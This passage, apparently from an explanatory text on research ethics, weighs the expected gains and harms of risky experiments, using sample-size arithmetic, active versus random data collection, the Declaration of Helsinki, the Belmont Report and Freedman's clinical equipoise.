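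The rule assumes that the trial gives the right answer, but 200 participants are probably too few to ensure that. If survival is 80% under the old policy and 85% under the new one, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the gain takes about 1,800 participants. The harm is then 180 lives and the expected gain for 10,000 people is only 80, so the experiment fails the rule. The expected gain would exceed the harm only with more than 22,500 future patients.

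In the lock example, whether an experiment is worthwhile depends heavily on how the data are collected. Suppose completing the protocol is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or −0.2 per patient, and an injury is worth −1. Under the rule, the active learner's 20 injuries are worthwhile if more than 200 people will use the answer. If doses are chosen by coin flip, more than 710 million people would have to use it.

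### Who may be asked to take the risk

Adding up gains and harms in this way ignores who receives them. A participant who dies does not benefit from the 100 lives saved later. The estimate of h may also be too low, which matters more when the harm is permanent because nobody can undo it afterwards.

Research ethics largely accepts this objection and doesn't judge experiments by the sum alone. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the search for knowledge never takes precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. Consent partly addresses the objection, but sepsis patients are often too ill to give it. The Belmont Report of 1979, which shaped American research rules, adds that researchers should not unduly recruit from groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

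In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a further condition, *clinical equipoise*, which requires experts as a group to be divided about which treatment is better. The example above would probably fail this test. If the experts agree that a new policy has only a 20% chance of being better and that participants would lose a tenth of a life on average, a doctor can't offer it in good faith, even though 100 exceeds 20. When equipoise does hold, the expected harm of being in the trial is close to zero, so the break-even rule is easy to satisfy. Equipoise is therefore the stricter condition, and it seems right to put it first when harm is permanent.

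But refusing to experiment can also harm people who never agreed to be put at risk. If nobody had run the randomised trial of hormone therapy, many more women would have been exposed to the therapy's risks without the monitoring that trial participants receive.

Active collection distributes harm somewhat more fairly, since later participants benefit from what happened to earlier ones, and a monitoring board can stop a trial when one treatment is clearly worse. But as results accumulate, equipoise weakens, while the learner may still need a few more patients on the treatment that looks inferior to confirm that it is. Someone has to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to stop recruiting volunteers.
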